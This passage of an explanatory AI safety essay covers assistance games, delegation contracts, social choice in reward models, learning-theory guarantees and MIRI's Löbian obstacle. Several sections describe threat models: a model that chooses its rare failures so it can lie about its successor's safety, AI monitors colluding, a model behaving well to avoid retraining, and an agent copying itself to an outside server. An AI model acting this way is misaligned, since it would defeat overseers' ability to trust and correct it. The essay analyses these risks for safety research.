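Finding the best plan in a more general assistance game remains hard. The human has reason to choose actions that teach the robot, and the robot has reason to interpret them as lessons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning that accounts for this is still too slow to do while the robot is running, even after an exponential improvement. Progress has been faster on the number of goals an assistant can consider. Earlier experiments used about ten reward parameters or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with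 about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A wider range makes it less likely that the human's actual goal is missing. If it is missing, the robot could become confident of a wrong one.

### Contracts and hidden actions

Economists have a long-standing theory of delegation, in which a principal, such as a company, sets incentives for an agent, such as an employee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that, unlike an employee, who arrives with his own interests, a machine has no inherent conflict with its designers. In their view, problems arise because the designers can't specify the right reward for every situation in advance, which economists study as incomplete contracting. But if training gives a model aims that nobody intended, the model becomes more like an employee.

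UK AISI also invites work on mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good results when the participants pursue their own ends. It wants rules that still work when the principal doesn't know what the agent can do. It cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that the best contract then pays the agent a fixed share of the output.

For example, suppose a worker gets 20% of profits. The firm knows of one action he can take, which earns 100 and costs him effort worth 5, leaving him 15. He may have other options that the firm doesn't know about. If he prefers one of them, it must leave him at least 15, so his 20% share is at least 15 and the profit is at least 75. The firm therefore keeps at least 60 whichever option he chooses, even without knowing them all.

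UK AISI points out that Carroll's result excludes actions, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. Suppose the worker finds a gamble that earns 200 half the time and loses 10,000 the other half. Wages can't be negative, so his expected pay is 20, which beats 15, but the firm loses 4,920 on average. For a very capable agent, the excluded actions are the ones that matter most. UK AISI's list of open problems includes finding the best rules when such actions are possible.

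AI systems differ from employees in two further ways that are harder to fit into existing theory. Developers can retrain a model in response to what it does, so a model that knows this may behave well to avoid being changed. And schemes in which AI systems monitor each other work only if the systems don't collude, but collusion may be easier for programs that can show each other their code. UK AISI asks exactly how independence should be defined for such schemes. These questions are useful to ask before anyone writes a proof, but economics doesn't yet answer them.

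### Combining many people's values

An assistance game usually has one human, while a powerful agent would affect many people who disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents the basic question, which is how to derive a collective ranking of some options from what individuals prefer. Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options, no procedure that uses only individual rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

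- It produces a consistent collective ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails the first. Suppose three voters rank options A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

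Arrow's theorem implies that a designer who combines people's values using only their rankings must give up one of the theorem's conditions. The designer can't decide which one by verifying the agent's software. The theorem doesn't imply that combining people's values is impossible, though it is sometimes read that way.

Companies that train language models already make this choice. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to score answers so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematics. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. This 18th-century voting rule gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below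 it, and it violates the third of Arrow's conditions.

Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B, 40 prefer B, and an answer gets one point from each person for every answer that person ranks below it. A wins by 60 points to 40. Now add a copy of B with slightly clumsier wording, which everyone ranks just below B. A gets two points from each of its 60 supporters, or 120. B gets one point from each of those 60 and two from each of the other 40, or 140, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This is a practical problem because language models produce near-copies all the time. One remedy, which comes with a proof, gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The proof assumes a measure of similarity, which someone has to choose.

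Actual reward models compute all scores from shared parameters rather than setting each answer's score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such a model can rank one answer below another even though every person preferred the first. This violates the mildest of Arrow's conditions, which no developer chose to give up.

### Comparing utility scales

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses more information than rankings. It assumes that each person's choices among gambles, and the group's, are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. It also assumes that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

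Harsanyi's theorem would settle the form of the goal for an agent that acts for many people. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a Friendly AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It argues that designers should leave out any separate term for equality, because intuitions about equality are less trustworthy than the theorem's axioms. But the axioms for groups are less secure than this argument suggests. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients. An equally weighted sum of the patients' expected utilities is the same whether the hospital chooses one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and they could reasonably reject an axiom rather than give up that intuition.

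The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. A person's choices determine her utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose a town must choose between a park and a library. Ann's utilities are 3 for the park and 1 for the library, and Bob's are 1 and 2. With equal weights, the park wins by 4 to 3. If Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten, the library wins by 21 to 13, yet Bob would make the same choices as before. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes the general point that, within expected utility theory, nobody can separate a person's weight from the person's utility.

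If a designer gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, someone who faces a choice between torture and freedom counts for no more than someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream. To avoid this, the designer needs numbers that measure well-being, but people's choices among gambles may not reveal it. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen had earlier made a related criticism and, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), thought the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.

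Pairwise comparisons of answers contain even less information. If half the annotators choose one answer and half the other, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may belong to two strongly opposed camps. The distinction matters in an example from Halpern and colleagues, where one answer gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities produces a tie, but multiplying them ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Under mild assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough to apply either rule. Designers can thus use social choice theory to work out what data to collect and what each rule will do with it, but choosing between adding and multiplying is a moral decision.

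### Do researchers need to study the brain?

When Helm published his course list in 2013, people disagreed about whether safety researchers must study how the brain realises human values. One argument for studying this is that values are facts about people, whose brains are shaped by evolution and upbringing, so a formal account that ignores this may not fit real people. The opposing argument is that researchers need only a general method for an agent to learn what people value, since a capable agent could do the neuroscience itself. Soares leaned towards the second view in practice. He names learning beneficial goals as one of three main challenges, but his guide doesn't list psychology or neuroscience among its basic subjects.

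The off-switch game gives a stronger reason to include the sciences of mind than any argument about what values are made of. The formula for the human's decisions depends only on the ratio U/β, where U is the action's value to her and β describes how she errs. If she allows an action 73% of the time, it may be worth 10 to her with β at 10, or 1 with β at 1. It could even be worth −10 with β at −10, which would mean she tends to choose against her own interests. Watching her decide about more actions would show how they compare with one another, but not whether she generally chooses well or badly. However much behavioural data a learning method has, it needs an assumption about how people err before it can infer what they want.

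Cognitive scientists can test such assumptions by giving people problems with known solutions and measuring how often fatigue, wording or a confident adviser leads them to a wrong answer. This is the most direct evidence available for q, and it fits the task that UK AISI now gives the field. But error rates measured on these easier questions may not carry over to the questions where a superintelligent agent most needs human supervision, because nobody knows the right answers to those.

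Neuroscience can sometimes distinguish mental states that behaviour alone doesn't, such as wanting and enjoying. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still showed facial signs of enjoying sugar but made no effort to get it. An observer who recorded only what the rats sought would have concluded that they didn't like sugar. People may have a similar gap between wanting and enjoying, for instance in addiction. An assistant that learned only from their choices would then help them get more of what they crave. Brain measurements might reveal the gap, but they can't show whether an assistant should help people get what they crave or what they enjoy.

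### Moral uncertainty

Moral philosophy studies what an agent should do, but philosophers disagree about the answer. The usual argument for involving them is that, given this disagreement, an agent should not treat any one moral view as certain. Many past societies accepted slavery, and an agent that had faithfully learned their values would have helped to maintain it. Present values may contain equally bad mistakes. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, propose weighting each moral theory's evaluation of an action by the probability that the theory is true.

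Suppose an agent has to decide whether to build a chicken farm. It assigns 90% probability to a theory on which animal suffering doesn't count and the farm is worth +1, and 10% to a theory on which the farm is worth −100. The expected value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the agent doesn't build. If the second theory's figure were −5, the expected value would be +0.4 and the agent would build. Neither theory fixes the exchange rate between them, which is the same problem as comparing Ann's and Bob's utilities. Moral uncertainty is a good reason for caution about irreversible actions, but it doesn't currently provide a formula for a specification.

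Even if the agent learns values from people, as supporters of assistance games propose, its designers can't avoid moral theory entirely, because someone has to decide whose behaviour it learns from. Chickens and future generations, for example, can't teach it by comparing answers or pressing a switch. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If he was right, there is no true utility function for the agent to learn, and an agent that is uncertain about which function a person has still wrongly assumes that she has one.

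A student may be unable to say whether a career in law would be better or worse for her than one in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make her favour law. Often it doesn't, and no utility function can represent that pattern. This is a problem for a proof that the agent maximises her utility, but less of a problem for the off switch, because she can still recognise many actions as plainly bad for her and stop them.

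The other way to avoid moral theory is to specify less. People with very different moral views can agree that a DNA synthesiser should not make smallpox, and that a program should not read files it has no permission to read. Where such a rule is enough, researchers can try to prove that a system follows it without first settling those moral differences. But a narrow rule leaves open which of the permitted actions the agent should take, and for an assistant with open-ended tasks, that leaves nearly everything undecided. Even setting the rule involves some moral judgement, since whoever lists the forbidden DNA sequences has to decide how much delay to new vaccines is acceptable.

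## What can learning theory guarantee about a trained system?

A rule about which files an assistant may read leaves most of its choices open, and developers settle the rest by training the model on examples. A large trained model has no lines of code that we could go through to prove how it behaves, so learning theory uses what is known about the examples and the training process to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

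Training examples never completely determine how a model behaves on other inputs. UK AISI points out that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ elsewhere. Which of them a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from the network's design and the training method.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) study a small case, training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. For example, "(())" is properly nested, but "))((" is not, even though it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data leave out every improperly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can fit all the examples either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Most of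 the 100 networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

### The standard guarantee

Take one function, chosen in advance, and measure its error rate on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Training picks the best of many candidate functions, and one of them may look good by luck. With N candidates, the probability that any of them misleads by more than t is at most N times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives, with 95% confidence,

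true error ≤ training error + √(ln(20N) / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points. But a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) candidates. Even with a billion examples, the margin is then about 240 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Finer bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how complex the learned solution is.

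Testing the finished model on fresh examples avoids the problem, since there is now only one candidate. If the model fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This bound falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. Zero failures in n trials therefore bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. The self-driving car's three million miles came from this rule. For a model that passes 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 failures a day if the model answers ten million questions a day.

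### Changed inputs and chosen failures

Both results assume that the inputs after deployment come from the same distribution as the examples. If a network that counts brackets passes a million tests drawn from its training distribution, the bound on its error rate for that distribution is three in a million. The network could still get nearly every string omitted from that distribution wrong. Developers can reduce the mismatch by continuing to train on inputs received after deployment, but UK AISI notes that this bounds only the average error, so a single serious error can still occur.

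The bounds also don't show which inputs the system will fail on. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team aims for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet its specification if training has enough good data, time and network capacity. Such a guarantee would usually still allow a small share ε of failures. Standard theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but the team warns that an advanced model might control them strategically.

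Suppose a model is guaranteed to answer dishonestly at most once in every 10,000 questions, and one question in 100,000 asks whether its successor is safe to release. If the failures are random, the model answers that question dishonestly at most one time in 10,000. If the model can choose when to fail, it can lie about its successor every time and still have only a tenth of the error rate the guarantee allows. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything, but this wouldn't help against a model that tells the same lie each time.

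An asymptotic guarantee also requires evidence that training reaches the solution the proof describes. According to the agenda, learning theory can show this only for convex problems, where the loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the examples) is shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, so UK AISI is interested in singular learning theory, which was designed for such models.

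### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning. Every setting of the network's parameters starts with some weight. After n examples, the learner multiplies that weight by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss. A solution's total weight is the sum of the weights of the settings near it. A solution can therefore have more weight because it fits the examples better, or because more nearby settings fit almost as well.

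The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of those neighbours shrinks as the limit on their loss tightens. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within t of the solution's shrinks roughly like t^λ as t approaches zero. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, u and v, and loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with loss below t form a strip whose width is proportional to √t, and λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², they would form a disc of area πt, and λ would be 1.

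Each direction that the data determine in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to λ, and directions in which the parameters can move freely add nothing, so λ is roughly half the number of parameters that matter. Rescaling the parameters can make a solution look flatter or sharper, but *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that such changes of coordinates leave λ the same.

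After n examples, a setting keeps a good share of its weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the solution's. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, or n^(−λ). The solution's total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the natural logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, while solution B is slightly less accurate but simpler, with a loss of 0.101 and λ = 20.

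| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 | 1,010 + 184 = 1,194 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 + 691 = 100,691 | 101,000 + 276 = 101,276 |

B wins at 10,000 examples and A at a million. The switch happens at about 386,000, where A's accuracy advantage, 0.001 × n, equals its complexity disadvantage, 30 log n. A learner can therefore settle on a simple approximation and abandon it much later, even if the kind of data it receives never changes. If two solutions fit the data equally well, as in the brackets example, the one with the smaller λ wins.

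Developers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the parameters slightly to reduce the error on a random batch of examples. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between this method and the Bayesian formula is an unproven hypothesis.

Physicists use almost the same mathematics. A physical system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so loss acts like energy and the number of examples like 1/T. The switch from B to A then resembles a change of phase, such as water freezing. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses methods from this area of physics to estimate how many examples a network needs to learn a given function. The less likely an untrained network is to resemble that function by chance, the more examples it needs. Developers might eventually use such estimates to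 predict how much data a network needs to pick up an unwanted skill, but the estimates concern how the number of examples grows with the size of the input, not its exact value.

### Testing the theory on real networks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for the predicted switch in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their 2.65-million-parameter networks saw sequences of numbers generated by a hidden rule and had to predict the next output. The rules came from a fixed set, whose size varied from 1 to 32,768 between networks. A network could memorise that set or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Networks trained on 128 rules or fewer ended up memorising. Those trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached the general method and then moved away from it, so their performance on new rules improved and later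 got worse. As the number of rules increased, the estimated λ of the memorising solution overtook that of the general one at about the number where this temporary approach first appeared, as the theory predicts.

The theory also predicts that the general method will always be replaced eventually. This never happened in networks trained on 362 rules or more, and Carroll and colleagues don't know whether the cause was too little training, too small a network, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

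*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from reward. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. The agent is a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and took the cheese on the way if it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

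Even the first mouse would have found the cheese in tests that always put it in the corner. So the theory helps explain how training can produce an agent that looks competent but ignores its goal. It is less reliable for inferring what the agent is doing at a given moment, because in the last stage the estimate of λ drifted down while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

Wang and Murfet used λ to steer training. They measured which bracket strings would raise the λ of each solution, then added more of those strings to the training data and trained 100 new networks. Adding strings that would be properly nested except for two extra closing brackets made the nesting solution more complex. All 100 networks then learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 31% to 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets instead raised average accuracy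 to 49.7%.

Both rules give the same answer for every added string, so someone checking the labels would find nothing that favoured either rule. This could help developers shape how a model generalises, but it is a risk if someone else can tamper with the data. Wang and Murfet expected the second set to work by raising the λ of the counting solution. It did work, but it lowered λ for both solutions, and by more for nesting.

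The evidence is weaker for language models. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, at 154 stages of its training. For each of its 144 components, they measured how much small changes to the parameters affected the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task, and how much removing the component did. Changes in the two measures from one stage to the next had a median correlation of 0.51, though much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the components' estimated λ and the effect of removing them was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

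Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the usual way of estimating λ, which averages the loss over random weight settings near the trained one. In Pythia-1B, the standard method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the loss near the trained setting. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a way to check such methods on networks whose exact λ is known from a theorem. The estimates seem to capture some aspect of complexity, since *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that in Pythia models they correlate closely with how far the model can be compressed, but this does not show that they can detect a harmful goal.

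### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tries to calculate a trained network's typical behaviour from its parameters. ARC calls such a calculation a heuristic argument. Like a proof, a heuristic argument works through the network's structure step by step. Where an exact calculation would be too hard, ARC assumes that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The result is an estimate, which may need revising if someone notices a connection that was left out.

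If a unit adds up many small, unrelated inputs, its total z will roughly follow a bell curve, say with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the unit outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the unit on any inputs. Estimating this average by sampling, with a standard error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 samples.

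Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, with partial funding from the Alignment Project. Their method tracks the averages and correlations of the units from layer to layer, along with statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. They tested it on networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, although the proof covers only units whose response is a polynomial.

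The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a high threshold. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. For about the same computation, their method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Supporting such a claim with the 3/n rule would take far more tests. With such estimates, a developer might one day train a model to avoid a disaster that never appeared in its training data.

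But these were random networks. Training gives a network structure, which breaks the assumption that its quantities are unrelated. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will need a record of the training process. They conjecture that, given such a record, calculation can always match sampling. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing a game. They call this conjecture bold, and their results are still far from it. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which exists for chess but not for the messages people send an assistant. The theorem bounds the error averaged over random networks, so it gives no protection against a network designed to fool the estimate.

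### Average case and worst case

The main argument for giving these fields priority is that they study the kind of system that companies are building. Today's most capable models come from training, and a theorem about agents with explicit utility functions may not apply to them. UK AISI also argues that if a theory of training let developers forecast that a run was heading towards deceptive behaviour, they could change it before the model did any harm and before they had paid for the whole run. The bracket experiment supports this argument, because researchers could never have distinguished the two kinds of network using tests drawn from the training distribution. The criticism about idealised agents also applies to part of learning theory, and UK AISI wants its guarantees to cover learners that can run on real hardware.

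The opposing argument is that nearly all of these results describe average or typical behaviour. The free energy formula predicts which solution a learner will probably find, but doesn't limit the harm that solution can do. UK AISI itself says that average-case arguments don't provide high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. If one prompt in a billion makes a model help with a weapon, ordinary users will seldom enter it, but an attacker can search for it. Developers can train models on deliberately difficult inputs, but UK AISI notes that the protection can generalise poorly and the training can make models worse at ordinary tasks.

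The usefulness of an average-case guarantee depends on how much damage a single failure can do. An agent that makes a million payments with an average failure rate of at most one in 10,000 could fail up to 100 times on average, whether the failures are random or the agent chooses them. If verified software limits each payment to $50, the expected loss is at most $5,000. But if one failure is enough for the agent to copy itself to an outside server, the same bound is nearly useless. UK AISI asks for research on restricting what a system can do when it fails. Such restrictions would make average-case guarantees much more useful, as long as the failure rate still holds after deployment.

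## Why was mathematical logic thought central?

An agent that designs a more capable successor can't predict everything it will do. If you could always predict a chess champion's next move, you could play as well as the champion. So the agent has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as knowing how it makes decisions. MIRI called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. It matters for safety because a proof about one agent is of little use if that agent can build another that the proof doesn't cover.

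MIRI's researchers turned to logic because proof was the clearest model they had of how an agent could trust its successor. An agent that accepts only proven claims doesn't need to follow its successor's thinking if it knows that the successor also accepts only proven claims. Soares calls reasoning about proofs "the best available formalism" until someone has a working theory of reasoning without enough time to deduce everything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an older design in which a program follows an ordinary policy while it searches for a proof that rewriting itself would do better. But two theorems about proofs make it difficult for an agent that relies on them to trust even an exact copy of itself.

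### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of deduction that a computer can check. Suppose T includes basic arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so some statements of arithmetic are in effect statements about proofs. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ", ¬ for "not", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, which T itself can express as ¬□⊥. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is:

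If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove "T proves G", since the proof of G can be verified within T, and this contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. This argument is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

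Martin Löb's theorem (1955) extends this from contradictions to any sentence φ. The arrow means "if … then":

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ added as an axiom. T′ proves that φ is false and that φ would be true if T proved it, so T′ proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to T′ being consistent, because if ¬φ led to a contradiction in T, T would prove φ. So T′ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. Hence ¬φ leads to a contradiction in T, and T proves φ.

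*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the result in terms of trust, saying that a proof system can't trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer". It also describes how close a theory can come to proving its own consistency. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms, and it proves that any finite set of them is consistent. It even proves that it can always do this. Since a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could go from "ZFC proves that these axioms are consistent" to "these axioms are consistent" for every finite set at once, but it can't make that inference.

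### An agent that can't approve its own copy

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose the water tank's controller is an agent of this kind. Let S(a) be the statement that action a leaves the tank at or below 100 litres. The controller takes action a only if it has found a proof of S(a) in T. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but runs on faster hardware and can find longer proofs.

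1. From the successor's code, the controller proves that if the successor does a, then □S(a).
2. It wants to conclude that if the successor does a, then S(a).
3. For this it needs □S(a) → S(a), for every action a that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(a) → S(a) only if T proves S(a) itself.

For a safe action, the controller could look for the proof of S(a) itself, but then it would have to do all the successor's work in advance. For an unsafe action, such as pouring 5 litres into a full tank, there should be no such proof. In this example, S(a) is the statement that 105 is at most 100. The controller can easily prove that this is false, so it only needs to prove that the successor won't find a proof of it. But if T never proves that 105 is at most 100, then T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

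A designer also cannot solve the problem by adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every sentence φ, where □ refers to the enlarged theory. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and the controller would approve any action. Without these axioms, the controller rejects a successor that would act exactly as it does but faster, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

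The obstacle arises when the only useful thing the agent knows about its successor's choices is that the successor has a proof for each of them. The controller that resets its shut-off level each night also modifies itself, but it avoids the obstacle because its code shows that it never opens the valve above 95 litres.

### Weaker theories for later generations

The controller can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₁ can take step 3 for a successor that uses T₀. But T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't do, so the successor can prove less than its predecessor and can't approve another agent that uses T₀. Repeating the construction a thousand times gives a theory T₁₀₀₀ that supports a thousand generations, which an agent that rewrote itself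 once a minute would use up in less than 17 hours.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tower of this kind in HOL, an interactive theorem prover. It relies on inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist (assuming it is consistent). If the embedded copy of the logic proves a formula by assuming that n such sizes exist, then the formula is true provided n + 1 exist. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had the work reviewed while deciding whether to fund MIRI. The external reviewer in its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought it was the first general-purpose prover to support such reasoning to any chosen depth, so that a program can check proofs about a program that checks proofs, and so on. One application would be an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never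 overwrite a certain file. Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet built a working example.

The chain of theories can also be infinite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen strength. One way to build such a sequence is to let each theory Uₙ consist of ordinary arithmetic plus axioms saying that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless one of the first n possible proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, a computer can check that none of them does, so an agent using Uₙ can approve one using Uₙ₊₁. But no theory in the sequence can prove that ZFC will never produce a contradiction, which keeps the theories from becoming inconsistent, as they would if each simply stated that everything the next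 one proves is true.

Every agent in this sequence can do ordinary arithmetic, which is enough for a water tank. But each agent is weaker than the one before, and the trust between them depends on a fact about set theory that is unrelated to the tank. Soares counts one infinite sequence of this kind among MIRI's favoured solutions but calls it partial. In another partial solution, Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", every generation uses the same theory, and the number of remaining levels is an unspecified parameter. Soares cites Fallenstein's report that mathematical strength still decreases in one version of this solution.

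Fallenstein and Soares later divided the agent into two parts. A suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and a verifier checks the proof and takes a default action if the check fails. As with proof-carrying code, the suggester can be arbitrarily complicated because nobody has to trust it. This makes the agent easier to analyse, since most improvements would go into the suggester. The split doesn't remove the obstacle, because the agent must still show that whatever the next verifier accepts is true. However, Fallenstein and Soares found a toy setting in which sound agents of this type can gain high confidence in similar ones.

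### What too much self-trust permits

Suppose the specification requires only that some controller eventually fill the tank. Each day's controller can fill it or leave the job to the next day's controller, which has the same design. It may leave the job only if it can prove that some later controller will do it.

The procrastination paradox arises if each controller may assume that whatever its successor proves is true. Today's controller reasons that tomorrow's will either fill the tank or have a proof that a later one will. It concludes that the tank will be filled either way, so it leaves the job. Every later controller does the same, so the tank is never filled and each controller has "proved" something false.

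With the finite chain of theories, the controller that uses T₀ can't prove anything about a successor's reliability, so it has to fill the tank itself. A deadline of one hour would have a similar effect. Soares takes the paradox to show that a good solution has to avoid both too little self-trust and too much. Several attempts have failed to do this. Paul Christiano and others devised a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. It avoided the usual paradoxes of self-reference, but it was unsound, and Fallenstein showed that it allows procrastination.

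### Is the obstacle real for practical agents?

No widely used AI system decides what to do by searching for proofs. Even if one did, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a proof-based agent must assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in. Its proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations.

Open Philanthropy's reviews are the most detailed published criticism from outside MIRI. Two of its technical advisers anonymously reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, and both doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One thought it probably wouldn't affect agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. But this adviser added that anyone who thought the question was easily settled had probably not engaged seriously with the argument that the obstacle matters.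 The other expected future agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic where it helps. For agents that did act on proofs, this adviser suggested easier solutions, such as a finite chain of theories or a modular design in which the agent improves some parts of itself while maintaining fairly weak properties.

The external reviewer was much more positive, calling the paper an important milestone and estimating that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Open Philanthropy commissioned the external reviews mainly to judge MIRI's progress, so this review is better evidence of the work's quality than of its relevance to AI safety.

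Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 for one year. Its advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems still rely on deep learning. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable.

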